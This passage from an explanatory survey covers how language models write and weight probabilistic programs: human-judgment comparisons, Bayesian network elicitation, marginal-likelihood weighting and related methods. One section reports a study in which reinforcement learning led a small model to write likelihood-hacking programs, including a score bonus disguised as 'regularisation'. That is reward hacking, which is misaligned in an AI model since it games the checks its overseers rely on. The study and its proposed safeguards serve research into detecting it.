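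The three sports were tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The tug-of-war scenario largely repeats the one from earlier research. The canoe-racing scenario has the same hidden causes, strength and effort, but the researchers devised it themselves, so the language model could not have seen it in a published paper. In the biathlon, which combines skiing and rifle shooting, shooting accuracy replaces effort. The researchers dropped a fourth sport, synchronized diving, after the judges' answers varied so much that they seemed not to have understood it.

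| Experiment | Background that judges and models received | Stories | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How each variable is distributed and how the variables combine | 18 | 78 (76 in the supplement) |
| 2 | The names of the main variables only | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new fact that another person had written | 9 | 20 |

A separate group of 20 people wrote the new facts for the third experiment. The researchers asked them to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their own prediction about a match. They wrote 81 comments, on subjects such as pulled muscles, energy drinks and athletes who had never raced before. The researchers discarded comments that had not moved the writer's prediction in the intended direction, seemed to come from a language model, or were longer than one sentence. From the rest, they picked nine that each concerned one athlete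 and one event or trait, leaving out general circumstances such as rain. The facts given to the judges and the system were therefore new but fairly simple.

Every experiment used the language model Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. For each story, the system simulated ten participants by writing a new program for each one. Each program returned 1,000 samples in the first two experiments and 500 in the third. For comparison, the same language model answered the questions without a program, both directly and with chain of thought (writing out its reasoning first). The researchers also ran a handwritten program for each sport in the first two experiments, but not in the third, because a program whose only variables are strength and effort cannot represent an energy drink.

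### How well the programs matched people

Wong and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. One was to compare people's average answers with the program's using R², the squared correlation. R² is 1 when one set of answers is an exact linear function of the other, even if the answers differ. For example, if people's averages on three questions are 20, 40 and 60 and a program's are 50, 55 and 60, R² is 1, even though the program is 30 points too high on the first question.

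They compared whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, they divided the 0–100 scale into ten bins. If every human click falls in the third bin, while a program puts half its samples there and half in the fifth, half of the probability has to move two bins, so the distance is 1 bin. The results were similar with total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the bins are.

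To set a baseline, the researchers repeatedly divided the judges into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. On both measures, the synthesized programs generally matched people about as well as the two halves matched each other. But the judges disagreed a good deal, so the range of agreement between halves was wide, and a program could fall within that range without matching people very closely.

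In many of the comparisons, both the synthesized and the handwritten programs also matched people's answers better than the language model's own answers did. The two kinds of answer from the language model often resembled each other more than they resembled people's answers. The difference in how well programs and direct answers matched people was larger for canoe racing than for the tug-of-war, although the two sports have nearly the same causal structure. For the biathlon, the programs and the language model's own answers matched people about equally well. Wong and colleagues suggest that the study participants, who said they were unfamiliar with the biathlon, may have reasoned about it differently from a language model trained on text about the sport.

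The programs' advantage was largest in the third experiment, where people had added new facts. This result is the most interesting because the handwritten programs could not handle these stories at all, but it is also based on the least data, with nine stories and 20 judges.

Some of the language model's worst answers involved upsets. In one canoe story, athlete A's team usually beats athlete C's but loses once. People judged C to be weaker than average. The language model judged C to be particularly strong, with or without chain of thought, and predicted that C's team would now beat A's. A probabilistic program can explain away the single loss as a temporary lack of effort. Wong and colleagues noticed this pattern by looking through individual cases and describe it as tentative.

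They offer two explanations for why the programs fit better. People's answers to related questions may be fairly coherent, and a program's answers are always coherent. Alternatively, writing a program may force the language model to attend to causes instead of the story's wording.

The experiments do not rule out a third explanation, that the worked examples helped. When the system wrote a program for canoe racing, its prompt included a handwritten program for tug-of-war that needed only small changes. The prompts for the direct and chain-of-thought answers included the story, the instructions that the human judges saw, and directions for answering, but no worked examples of reasoning about another sport. Some of the programs' advantage may come from the researchers' own models of sport. One could separate the effect of the examples from the effect of running code by giving the language model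 the same examples and asking it to reason from them without running any code.

### Errors between the words and the code

The system writes its background knowledge in English before coding it, so a reader can compare the two. Wong and colleagues did so and found several kinds of error. In some programs, the English description based the winner on the average speed of a team's rowers, but the code did not take an average. They regard this as fairly minor. If the code used a sum, the error could hardly change who wins in the first two experiments, because every match was between two pairs, and the pair with the higher sum also has the higher average. However, the predicted margin could double, and a sum, unlike an average, would favour a pair racing against a single rower.

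Handling time was a more serious problem. Many programs in the third experiment did not carry an injury forward into later matches, even when the comment indicated that they should. The researchers solved this by giving the system a library of functions for before, during and after, with an example of their use. The language model could then apply the idea to new injuries, but it had difficulty creating such an abstraction by itself, so the success with Kay's shoulder depended on code that people had supplied.

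Even the examples that the paper presents as reasonable contain discrepancies. The helper function for Kay's injury is named `any_previous_time_inclusive`. If "inclusive" means that the current match counts too, the injury also weakens Kay in the match Kay won, and the win becomes stronger evidence of Kay's strength than it should be. According to the English in another program, an energy drink affects the match in which the athlete takes it. The code multiplies the athlete's pull by 1.3 if `took_energy_drink(athlete)` is true, but this function does not refer to any match, so the boost applies to all of them.

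The program for a newcomer to canoe racing is further from the text. The comment said that Quinn was in his first competition and had spent far fewer hours on the water than anyone else. The language model added that an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and "is probably less strong". The code then defines an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds:

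```
inexperienced(athlete) = effort(athlete) < effort_threshold
                         and strength(athlete) < strength_threshold
```

This makes a strong newcomer impossible, although the English wording was only "probably". The code also has no variable for skill, which hours on the water would normally improve. Its prediction that Quinn will do badly may well match what people would predict, but few of them would give the same reason.

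The programs were also too similar to one another. Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers in the first experiment, which gave detailed background, with those in the second, which gave brief background. R² between the two was 0.99 or higher for questions about strength, 0.95 to 0.98 for predictions, and 0.76 to 0.92 for effort and shooting accuracy. People's answers agreed less closely across the two experiments, and least of all in canoe racing, where people seem to have filled in the missing rules differently. Wong and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between programs to the examples in the prompt. The system's settings probably contributed too. For each simulated participant, it wrote only one translation of the observations and one program, both with little randomness, and it always kept the background description that the language model rated highest of eight.

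Each simulated participant used a single program, which fits the hypothesis that a person reasons with one mental model at a time. The researchers pooled the ten programs' answers, weighting each program equally. The next section describes methods that weight many programs.

### A comparison with people

All three experiments measured the programs against people's judgments. Matching those judgments is different from being faithful to the text, the language model or the world. By this standard, a program that reproduced people's mistakes about the breast-cancer test would score better than one that gave the correct 8%. The tournaments were also fictional, so Peyton and Kay had no true strength against which the answers could be checked.

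The results also do not show that the programs express what Llama believes. The third experiment suggests that they do not, because the programs matched people better than Llama's own answers did, so the two must have differed. In the story of the canoeists A and C, Llama answered that C was strong, but the programs it had written implied that C was weak. The programs' closer agreement with people is not evidence that they better express what Llama has learned about sport, though one could regard them that way.

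The comparison also left out reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Wong and colleagues expected these models to answer the questions better, but also to write better programs if the system used them, so they could not predict which approach would perform better. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, they report additional ablations, which are tests with parts of the system removed, but still claim that the system outperforms "the base LM alone". Language models have improved so much since Llama-3.1-70B that its mistakes about upsets are weak evidence about how current models would do.

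Some later research uses newer models to write programs that explain behaviour. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash edited correct solutions to visual puzzles from the ARC collection, producing 8,246 distinct valid programs for rules that people may have followed when they answered wrongly. The study again aims to reproduce behaviour, though in puzzles with definite answers. It does not test whether a reasoning model could do without the Model Synthesis Architecture.

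### Asking for the numbers in a Bayesian network

To check whether a language model's background knowledge is accurate, we need situations whose probabilities someone has already established. Bayesian networks provide many of these. A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. The medical program from the first section could be written as a Bayesian network with an arrow from each disease to the cough.

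Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, took 80 networks from a public collection of more than 200, on subjects from healthcare to finance. They gave language models the graph and a description of each variable, and asked for the probabilities. People had already fixed the variables and dependencies, so the language models supplied only the numbers, each in answer to an explicit question. In the Model Synthesis Architecture, the language model chose the variables and dependencies as well.

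The researchers asked either for the whole distribution at once or for the probability of each possibility separately, such as how probable it is that a smoker has lung cancer and how probable it is that a smoker does not. Separate answers might not add up to one. If they are 0.2 and 0.7, dividing each by their sum of 0.9 gives about 0.22 and 0.78. This makes the table coherent but hides the inconsistency in the original answers.

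They measured accuracy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the published network and the estimated one. In its usual form, for a true distribution P and an estimate Q, this is

D = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical. If the true probability of a disease is 20%, an estimate of 10% has a divergence of 0.04 (with natural logarithms), and an uninformed estimate of 50% has one of 0.19. An estimate of 1% scores 0.43, which is worse than knowing nothing. The measure punishes overconfidence heavily, so a uniform distribution, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, is harder to beat than it looks.

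GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all did better than the uniform distribution, both when asked for a whole distribution and when asked about each possibility separately. The improvement was only weakly significant (p < 0.1) for DeepSeek-V3 with both kinds of question and for GPT-4o mini with whole distributions. Asking about each possibility separately gave better results for seven of the eight models tested. The models were using what the variables meant, since their answers were only slightly better than random numbers when the researchers swapped the variable names at random. One such swap turned a question about smoking and cancer into one about construction time and cancer.

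Nafar and colleagues also tried using token probabilities directly, such as the probability that the next word is "True". The resulting tables were worse than random numbers, which is strong evidence for the first section's distinction between how likely a word is and how likely the event is. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without extended reasoning, and telling the models to answer without explanation made no difference to the overall results. Estimating how common something is may depend more on recall than on reasoning. These results don't show how a reasoning model would do in the Model Olympics, where most of the difficulty lies in combining several pieces of evidence.

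Accuracy varied by subject and model. GPT-4o did best on medical networks, Gemini 1.5 Pro on business and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering. Claude was the most accurate where the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the least accurate where they were spread out, as one would expect from an overconfident estimator. The language models could not accurately estimate the probabilities in a network for predicting dust explosions in factories, in which some variables have four or five possible values.

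### Correcting the numbers with data

A table obtained in this way can serve as a prior. Nafar and colleagues combine it with observed cases as though the language model had contributed a certain number of cases of its own. If the language model gives possibility i the probability qᵢ, and cᵢ of the observed cases fall under it, the combined estimate is

pᵢ = (α qᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total number of observed cases)

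where α is the number of imaginary cases that the language model's opinion is worth. Suppose that α is 10, the language model puts the probability of a disease at 0.2, and three of five observed patients have it. The data alone would give 60%. The combined estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 33%. With a uniform prior of the same weight, it would be 53%.

With GPT-4o's estimates as the prior, three observed samples produced a more accurate network than 30 samples without a prior. The prior still helped a little with 1,000 samples, because some combinations of conditions rarely appear even in that many. With 10,000 samples, the data alone produced the most accurate network.

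The researchers also checked whether better tables lead to better predictions. They took nine data sets with a category to predict, such as whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*, and scored the predictions with macro F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each category. They used two kinds of graph. In a naive Bayes graph, the category points to all the other variables. For the second kind, an algorithm called hill climbing searched for a graph that suited the data. The averages over the nine data sets were:

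| Training cases | Naive Bayes, data alone | Naive Bayes, with GPT-4o's prior | Hill climbing, data alone | Hill climbing, with GPT-4o's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The gains were statistically significant with 10 and 20 cases but not with the full data. The hill-climbing figures for small samples are somewhat artificial, because the algorithm had found the graph using the full training data, and only the probabilities came from 10 or 20 cases.

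Without any data, GPT-4o's numbers averaged only 0.61 on the naive Bayes graphs and 0.57 on the others, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. The results varied widely across data sets. On one heart-disease data set with the hill-climbing graph, GPT-4o's numbers scored 0.87, better than the 0.83 from the full data. On 1984 votes in the US House of Representatives, they scored 0.24, compared with 0.94 from the data. Random guessing would have scored 0.52, so GPT-4o must have had some of the important relationships backwards, an error that showed up only in the comparison with real votes.

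Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring how well a language model's estimates match the world, although the published networks are an imperfect standard. Where data are scarce, builders of such networks often rely on expert judgment, so agreement with a published table can mean agreement with experts and not with measured frequencies. The networks were also public before the experiments, and Nafar and colleagues cannot rule out that the language models saw some of them in training. They recommend treating the estimates as a starting point in medicine and engineering, and checking a language model's record in a subject before relying on its numbers there, as one would check a human expert's credentials.

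## How can a language model's own probabilities enter a program?

Llama wrote the 5% chance of an injury in Kay's program as text. It generated "0.05" just as it generated the variable names, and only the program uses that number as a probability. Llama also computed token probabilities while it wrote, but the software normally discards them after drawing each token. Nafar and colleagues found that token probabilities, when read directly, are a poor guide to the probabilities of events.

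Other researchers use the language model's probabilities less directly. They can determine how often each program appears among many drafts, or which digits appear in a program. A program can also draw words from these probabilities while it runs, or they can be used to measure how strongly a sentence supports one program over another.

### Many drafts, weighted by the data

A language model that receives the same description many times will write many different programs. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, combines all their answers, and gives more weight to the programs that fit the observed data. If t is the description, x the data, m a program and z the quantity to predict, the answer is

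P(z | x, t) = Σ P(m | x, t) × P(z | x, m)

where the sum runs over all programs, and the weight of each program is

P(m | x, t) ∝ P(m | t) × P(x | m)

The sign ∝ means the weights are rescaled to add up to one. P(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes program m when given the description, and P(x | m) is the program's marginal likelihood.

One of Domke's test problems shows how the weights work. A user has noted whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to know whether it will rain on the next. It rained on only 8 of the 22 days, but these include the last three, and the wet and dry days come in runs. The weather was the same as on the day before 17 times out of 21. (Domke gives 14 out of 21, but the printed record contains only four changes.) A language model might write either of these programs:

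```
# Program A: the days are independent
r = uniform(0, 1)
rain(day) = flip(r)

# Program B: the weather tends to repeat
s = uniform(0, 1)
rain(day 1) = flip(0.5)
rain(day)   = the same as the day before   if flip(s)
              the opposite                 otherwise
```

To find the marginal likelihoods, we average the probability of the whole record over every possible value of r or s:

Program A: ∫ r⁸ (1 − r)¹⁴ dr = 1 / 7,354,710

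Program B: ½ × ∫ s¹⁷ (1 − s)⁴ ds = 1 / 263,340

The record is therefore about 28 times as probable under program B. Suppose that the language model nevertheless writes program A three times as often. The weights are then:

| Program | Share of drafts | Weight after seeing the data | Chance of rain on the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent days | 75% | 10% | 0.375 |
| B, repeating weather | 25% | 90% | 0.783 |

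The weighted answer is 0.74. A flat average, which weights the programs only by how often the language model writes them, would give 0.48.

In the real experiment, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs in the language Stan, and 960 of them ran. The unweighted average was 0.573 and the weighted answer was 0.793. Nearly all the weight went to one program that tracked dependencies over several days.

Domke's system draws programs from the language model and weights each one by its marginal likelihood alone. Programs that the language model favours turn up more often, which has the same effect as multiplying by P(m | t). The system never computes P(m | t) itself, because some companies don't reveal it and because Domke has the language model think in words before it writes code, so the same program could follow many different trains of thought.

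The wording of the description matters because it changes the drafts. In another test, a coin came up heads in 14 of 20 tosses. One description called it almost certainly a standard penny, another said it looked like one at first glance, and a third said it was visibly bent. The tosses were the same, but the final estimates of the coin's bias differed in the way these descriptions suggest.

Weighting is limited to the programs that the language model writes. In the hardest problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 192 of 16,384 programs ran on the smaller data set and 71 on the larger. With the larger set, weighting was clearly better than the flat average. Domke saw no obvious improvement in problems about election polls and city temperatures.

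P(m | t) is the probability that a language model writes a particular program text, though Domke treats it as a prior over models of the world. A language model may often write the independent-days program because textbooks are full of such programs, even if it doesn't tend to answer that rain has no pattern when asked. When there is little data, programming conventions can therefore determine the answer, though they matter little with enough data.

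### When the weights mislead

Marginal likelihoods multiply over observations, so small differences between programs grow quickly. If one program assigns each observation 20% more probability than another, its marginal likelihood is 38 times as high after 20 observations and 83 million times as high after 100. This is reasonable if one of the programs is right, but if all of them are wrong, the method still puts almost complete confidence in the least wrong one.

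*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Domke co-wrote, reports this pattern in three tasks about losses from natural hazards in US counties. A language model wrote 250 candidate programs for each task, and under marginal-likelihood weighting one program always received at least 99.8% of the total weight.

The researchers then tried stacking, which fits each program with one observation left out and chooses the weights so that the mixture predicts the left-out observations well. Stacking divided most of the weight between two programs, for example 76% and 24% for hurricanes. Stacking and the earlier method predicted ten new counties about equally well. For inland floods, their scores agreed to three decimal places although the weights were quite different, which suggests that the two programs made almost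 the same predictions. Spreading weight over such similar programs adds little real uncertainty, and Bhide and colleagues do not claim that the stacking weights measure the true uncertainty.

The weights can also depend on how the language model phrases its code. Computing a marginal likelihood exactly is usually impossible, so Domke's system uses a lower bound, an estimate that tends to fall short of the true value. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, shows that it can fall short by different amounts for two programs that describe exactly the same model. The main example is a standard problem in statistics about the effect of coaching in eight schools. One can write the effects in two ways:

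```
# Directly
effect(school) = normal(average, spread)

# As a rescaled standard draw
standard(school) = normal(0, 1)
effect(school)   = average + spread × standard(school)
```

Both programs produce the same distribution of effects, so their marginal likelihoods are identical. But with a simple and common form of the bound, the second program received 6.1 times the weight of the first. When Xu imitated Domke's more careful procedure, with 20 samples per estimate, the ratio was 1.9 for eight schools and 8.9 for an artificial problem with 64 groups. A rival program whose true marginal likelihood is only a little over half as high could therefore outrank the first version of the eight-schools model.

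In some other problems the direct form received more weight, so always rewriting programs in one style would not fix this. The form also depends strongly on which language model writes the program. Among 360 programs from six models, the share in the direct form ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Xu's remedy is to generate alternative versions of each program, confirm numerically that they are equivalent, and keep the one with the highest bound.

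### Programs that cheat on the score

If a system rewards programs for a high marginal likelihood, the easiest way to score well may be to break the rules of probability. Suppose a program assigns probability 0.9 to heads and also 0.9 to tails. Its likelihood for any ten tosses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while a fair coin's is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Weighting these two programs by marginal likelihood would give the invalid one 99.7% of the weight, although it predicts nothing about the tosses.

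The fault becomes visible when we add up the probabilities of everything that could have happened. For the fair coin, the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses have probabilities that add up to 1. For the other program they add up to 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, turn this into a definition. If Z(y) is the marginal likelihood that a program reports for data y, the program is likelihood hacking if, for some setting of its inputs,

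∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

where the integral, or for coin tosses the sum, covers all possible data. An honest program can make one outcome more probable only by making others less probable.

Popular probabilistic programming languages allow such programs because some of the constructs involved have legitimate uses. For example, PyMC's `Potential` function adds any chosen amount to the log of the score, and experts use it to encode special priors. A program can also read the data before predicting them. If it sets the chance of heads to 1 when the toss was heads and to 0 when it was tails, each outcome gets a likelihood of 1, so the likelihoods of the two possible outcomes sum to 2 instead of 1.

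To see whether training would produce such programs, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote about 800 PyMC programs to explain the results of three coin tosses, and the reward for each valid program was its log marginal likelihood. Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could check a program by adding up its likelihoods for all eight. This check found a hacking program by the fifth round in both training runs.

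A program that computes a valid probability cannot score above zero in this setting, because no probability exceeds one and the log of one is zero. Some of the generated programs scored 20, the maximum the researchers allowed, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. One program contained a bonus labelled "regularisation", the name of an ordinary statistical technique. The bonus grew as the coin's estimated chance of heads approached one half, and at 0.6 it already multiplied the likelihood by ten billion.

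Such programs remained rare. Only 64 of 17,522 valid programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other had a reward above zero, and both runs stopped before 30 rounds. The instructions also listed `Potential` among the permitted constructs, so the language model did not have to discover it. Across seven language models without this training, a rough automatic check flagged fewer than 1% of programs. Even that rate could matter for a method such as Domke's, because a single program with a large enough bonus would receive almost all the weight among a thousand drafts.

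Karwowski and colleagues propose a restricted language as a remedy. A program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot use it before then. It also cannot add arbitrary amounts to the score, or add two probability distributions together without rescaling them. They prove that the probabilities any program in this language assigns to the data add up to 1. Each data point contributes one proper distribution, given the points before it, so the total stays at 1 however many points there are. Among such programs, a higher expected score on new data means a closer match to the process that produced the data.

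The practical checkers built on these rules are promising but lightly tested. The one for PyMC rejected all 20 hacking programs the researchers picked from the highest scorers and accepted the one honest program they tried. In a short training run with a checker for Stan, the system penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `Potential`. The rules also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fitted the rules with no changes or only mechanical ones. The researchers estimate that adding proper priors and built-in support for mixtures would raise this to 79.5%.

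A program can satisfy all the rules and still be a poor model, for example by treating a bent penny as a fair coin. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) addresses both faulty and unreliable programs. It forces a small language model to use valid distributions with valid parameters, then fits the program and runs diagnostic checks. If the checks fail, the language model rewrites the prior or the part that describes the data. Kanda and colleagues report that the results often match or surpass those of much larger models such as OpenAI's o3.

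### Turning digits into random variables

The methods described so far need many complete programs, each generated by a separate run of the language model. Garg and colleagues instead reuse a single program by keeping the token probabilities that the software would otherwise discard.

In their example, the user asks for a function that adds the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime number. The language model writes a function that returns `0 + 2`. The first number is wrong, since the smallest positive even number is 2, and the answer should be 4. But when the language model wrote the 0, it also assigned probabilities to the other digits. Garg and colleagues replace the 0 with a random variable that has these probabilities:

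```
X ~ the language model's probabilities for the next token
    after "def solution(): return"
return X + 2
```

Suppose the language model gave 0 a probability of 60%, 2 a probability of 30% and 1 a probability of 10%. The software excludes the program it already has, so each new draw has a 75% chance of picking 2. Five draws are then almost certain to include a correct program, and they take almost no extra compute because the language model does not have to run again.

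In full programs, the method treats every digit, comparison sign, arithmetic operator and assignment operator in this way. It doesn't do this for longer names and expressions, because a language model can split the same text into tokens in many ways, and adding up the probabilities of all the splits is generally too hard.

The new programs follow the language model's own distribution only under an assumption about independence. If token j is one of those that the method redraws, every later token i must satisfy

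P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) = P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens except xⱼ)

This assumption means that the language model would have continued in the same way whatever digit it had written at position j. This is generally false, because language models compute each token from all the preceding ones. Suppose a language model adds 2 and 3 by writing "2 + 3" half the time and "3 + 2" the other half. If it has written "2 + 3", its probabilities for the first digit are 50% for 2 and 50% for 3, but its probability of 3 for the second digit is 100%, because the first was 2. The only new program that redrawing the digits can produce is "3 + 3", which this language model would never write. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are not faithful to the language model's distribution without the assumption, but argue that the samples are useful in practice.

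They tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, with three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Programs per problem | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generated | 24.94 | 72.63 | 82.71 |
| 1 generated, 5 redrawn from it | 28.51 | 76.19 | 84.76 |
| 5 generated | 42.53 | 86.20 | 91.20 |
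| 5 generated, 5 redrawn from each | 49.13 | 89.08 | 93.02 |

Redrawing helps in every column, but a freshly generated program is worth much more than a redrawn one.

Whether a problem counts as solved depends on the verifier, the part of the system that checks the candidate programs. For GSM8K, the verifier compares each program's result with the correct answer from the data set, so a problem counts as solved if any candidate gives the right number. Someone without the correct answer would not know which of the six programs to trust.

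A verifier that uses an answer key can also reward wrong reasoning, because it cannot distinguish a real correction from a change that happens to give the right answer. In one problem, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, and the question is how much feed remains for the last meal after the first two. The language model computed the daily total as 20 × 3 × 3. A redrawn program has 20 × 3 × 1, which gives the right total, although nothing in the story calls for multiplying by 1. The change is a real correction in another problem, where Amy is two years younger than Corey and the redrawn program replaces a plus with a minus.

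The results on CRUXEval, a set of programming puzzles, are easier to interpret. Each puzzle gives a Python function and asks for an input that makes it return a particular output. The verifier checks a candidate by running the function, so it uses only what the puzzle supplies. With one generation and five redrawn answers, the score rose from 30.87 to 37.37 for the smallest model and from 57.12 to 60.62 for the largest.

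### Uncertainty about the text and uncertainty about the world

The language model's probabilities describe which program it might have written. The 60% for the digit 0 in the example is the probability that the model would write 0, not that the smallest positive even number is 0. That number is always 2. In the medical program from the first section, `flip(0.2)` describes patients, some of whom have colds and some of whom do not.

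Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in the same line. Suppose a language model is writing `cold = flip(0.2)`, and after "0." it assigns 60% to the digit 2, 30% to 1 and 10% to 3. If we redraw the digit each time, a single patient has a cold with probability

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.18

For one patient, this is the same as writing `flip(0.18)`. For ten patients it is different, because one draw of the digit applies to all of them. The chance that none of the ten has a cold is 17% if we draw the digit once for all ten and 14% if we fix the probability at 0.18.

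The calculation assumes that the digit probabilities express how common colds might be. The language model may give 2 a higher probability because 0.2 is a round number, or because published programs contain the same line. Lipkin and colleagues had a similar problem with their thresholds for "strong", and needed human answers to set the width of the distribution.

Data can change what such probabilities represent. Domke's method judges drafts with different digits by how well they explain the same observations, and with enough observations the digits in the favored drafts reflect the patients. This does not happen in the method of Garg and colleagues, where the verifier selects programs that give the right answer and the token probabilities only determine which candidates it checks.

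### Calling a language model from inside a program

A program can also use a language model as one of its sources of randomness. In 2020, Lew, Tessler and colleagues, in *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, wrote the structure of their programs by hand and had a language model supply everyday knowledge while the programs ran. In slightly simplified form, their program about household objects is:

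```
room   = noun("There are many rooms in a home, such as the [?].")
item   = noun("... objects in the (room), such as this [?].")
price  = quantity(item, "dollars")
weight = quantity(item, "grams")
```

The function `noun` uses the language model XLNet to fill in the blank, and takes XLNet's probability for each word as the probability of that object. The function `quantity` fits a curve to the prices or weights that web pages mention together with the noun, without using a language model.

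A user can now condition the program on the room being a kitchen and the price being $50, and ask which object it is. The probability of each object is proportional to XLNet's probability for the word multiplied by how typical a $50 price is for that object. Suppose XLNet assigns 6% to "knife" and 2% to "kettle", but $50 is six times as typical a price for a kettle as for a knife. The kettle is then twice as probable as the knife. The actual program suggested kettles, saucepans and mixers.

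The researchers asked 113 people to name objects in this way, and also to guess what two friends had bought, and at what kind of shop, from the totals they spent. They then compared the programs with language models that saw the same evidence in a single prompt, XLNet for the objects and GPT-2 for the shopping. The programs assigned a higher probability than the language model to 71% of the people's answers about objects and 73% of those about shopping. On average, the programs' probabilities were higher by a factor of about 2.4 for objects and 11 for shopping. Both language models are now very old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The results also exclude answers outside XLNet's vocabulary, which made up more than a third of those about shopping.

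The failures are informative because they can be traced to particular lines of the program. Two people said that a 15-pound object in a bathroom might be shampoo. The program gave this answer an especially low probability when the price was $90, because it draws price and weight separately once it has chosen the object. A person can think of a bulk purchase, which would explain both. The program also gave "tablet" a low probability for something light and expensive, because `quantity` had learned the word in the sense of a pill.

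The program treats the probability XLNet gives a word after "objects in the kitchen, such as this" as the probability of finding that object in a kitchen. However, Lew and colleagues point out that people rarely talk about things that are truly common sense. A reader of the program can see that the price depends on the object, but the knowledge of what kitchens contain remains in XLNet's weights.

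### A sentence as evidence

A token probability needs no reinterpretation if the event in question really is a piece of text. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, use it in this way in an agent that learns simple video games from its own play and from advice that earlier players wrote. The games consist of coloured squares whose behaviour the agent has to discover. It keeps 20 candidate programs, each of which states a complete set of rules, and weights them by

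P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where T is a candidate program, E is the agent's experience in the game and L is the advice. The prior P(T) favours programs with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent simulates its own moves under the candidate rules and counts how often the simulations produce what it actually saw.

To compute P(L | T), the system gives Llama-3.1-70B a description of the rules in T, prompts it to write advice for a new player, and calculates the probability that it would produce exactly the message the agent received. Suppose the message is "avoid yellow at all cost!". Llama might assign this message a probability of one in 100 million under rules in which yellow squares kill the player, and one in 100 billion under rules in which yellow is harmless. Both probabilities are tiny because there are many ways to phrase advice, but the first is 1,000 times the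 second. If the two sets of rules were equally probable before the message, the rules in which yellow kills the player now have a probability of 99.9%.

Colas and colleagues acknowledge that Llama is not an accurate model of how people write, but reply that only the ratios between candidates affect the result. Those ratios can still be wrong. If people were only 20 times as likely to write this message when yellow is deadly, the correct probability would be 95%. The experiments tested the ratios indirectly, by measuring how well the agent played.

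The method worked on that measure. Across ten games, advice from human players reduced the median number of attempts needed from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent and from 4 to 2.25 for people. Llama playing by itself never completed more than one level of any game.

Part of the benefit came from a second use of the language model. After reading the advice, Llama also answers multiple-choice questions about individual rules, and the probabilities it assigns to the answers guide which changes to a candidate program the agent tries. Removing these suggestions lowered learning speed by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama only scored the message, the agent still did slightly better than it did without advice.

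The agent gained more from advice written by other agents than from advice written by people. Llama both writes the agents' messages and estimates how probable messages are, so its scores may be more accurate for agents' advice, which could explain the difference. Colas and colleagues instead attribute it to style, because people's messages included analogies, such as "orange is like terminator", that the agent had difficulty using.

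About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and the formula has no term for a mistaken author. In one game, a message warned against harmless green squares, and both the agent and the person who received it avoided green for the first three episodes. As a result, they missed the evidence from play that could have corrected their belief.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes keeping language models' probabilities on a far larger scale, in knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple statements such as "Andrea likes Ferrari". Today, software that extracts such statements from web pages computes a confidence for each one, stores those above some threshold as facts, and discards the numbers. Soru would have small language models extract the statements and would keep the models' log-probabilities as initial degrees of belief, to be updated with later evidence.

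Soru would use definitions to keep these beliefs coherent. Every cup is by definition a container, so an object cannot be more likely to be a cup than a container. If a vision system reports 0.9 for "cup" and 0.6 for "container", Soru would move the numbers to the nearest values that satisfy this rule. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, both become 0.75. But if 0.9 was a good estimate for "cup", this change makes it worse.

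An extraction probability measures how confident a language model is that a text makes a particular claim. Suppose a website states plainly that a person has visited Ibiza. A language model might be 98% sure that the website says this, but the website could still be wrong. If 70% of the website's statements of this kind are true, the probability that the person has visited Ibiza should be about 0.98 × 0.7, or 69%. Soru notes that extraction probabilities also vary with the language model and the phrasing, and asks that each one come with information about calibration and source reliability. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well probabilities calculated this way would match reality.

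## Does the network contain a world model that could be read out directly?

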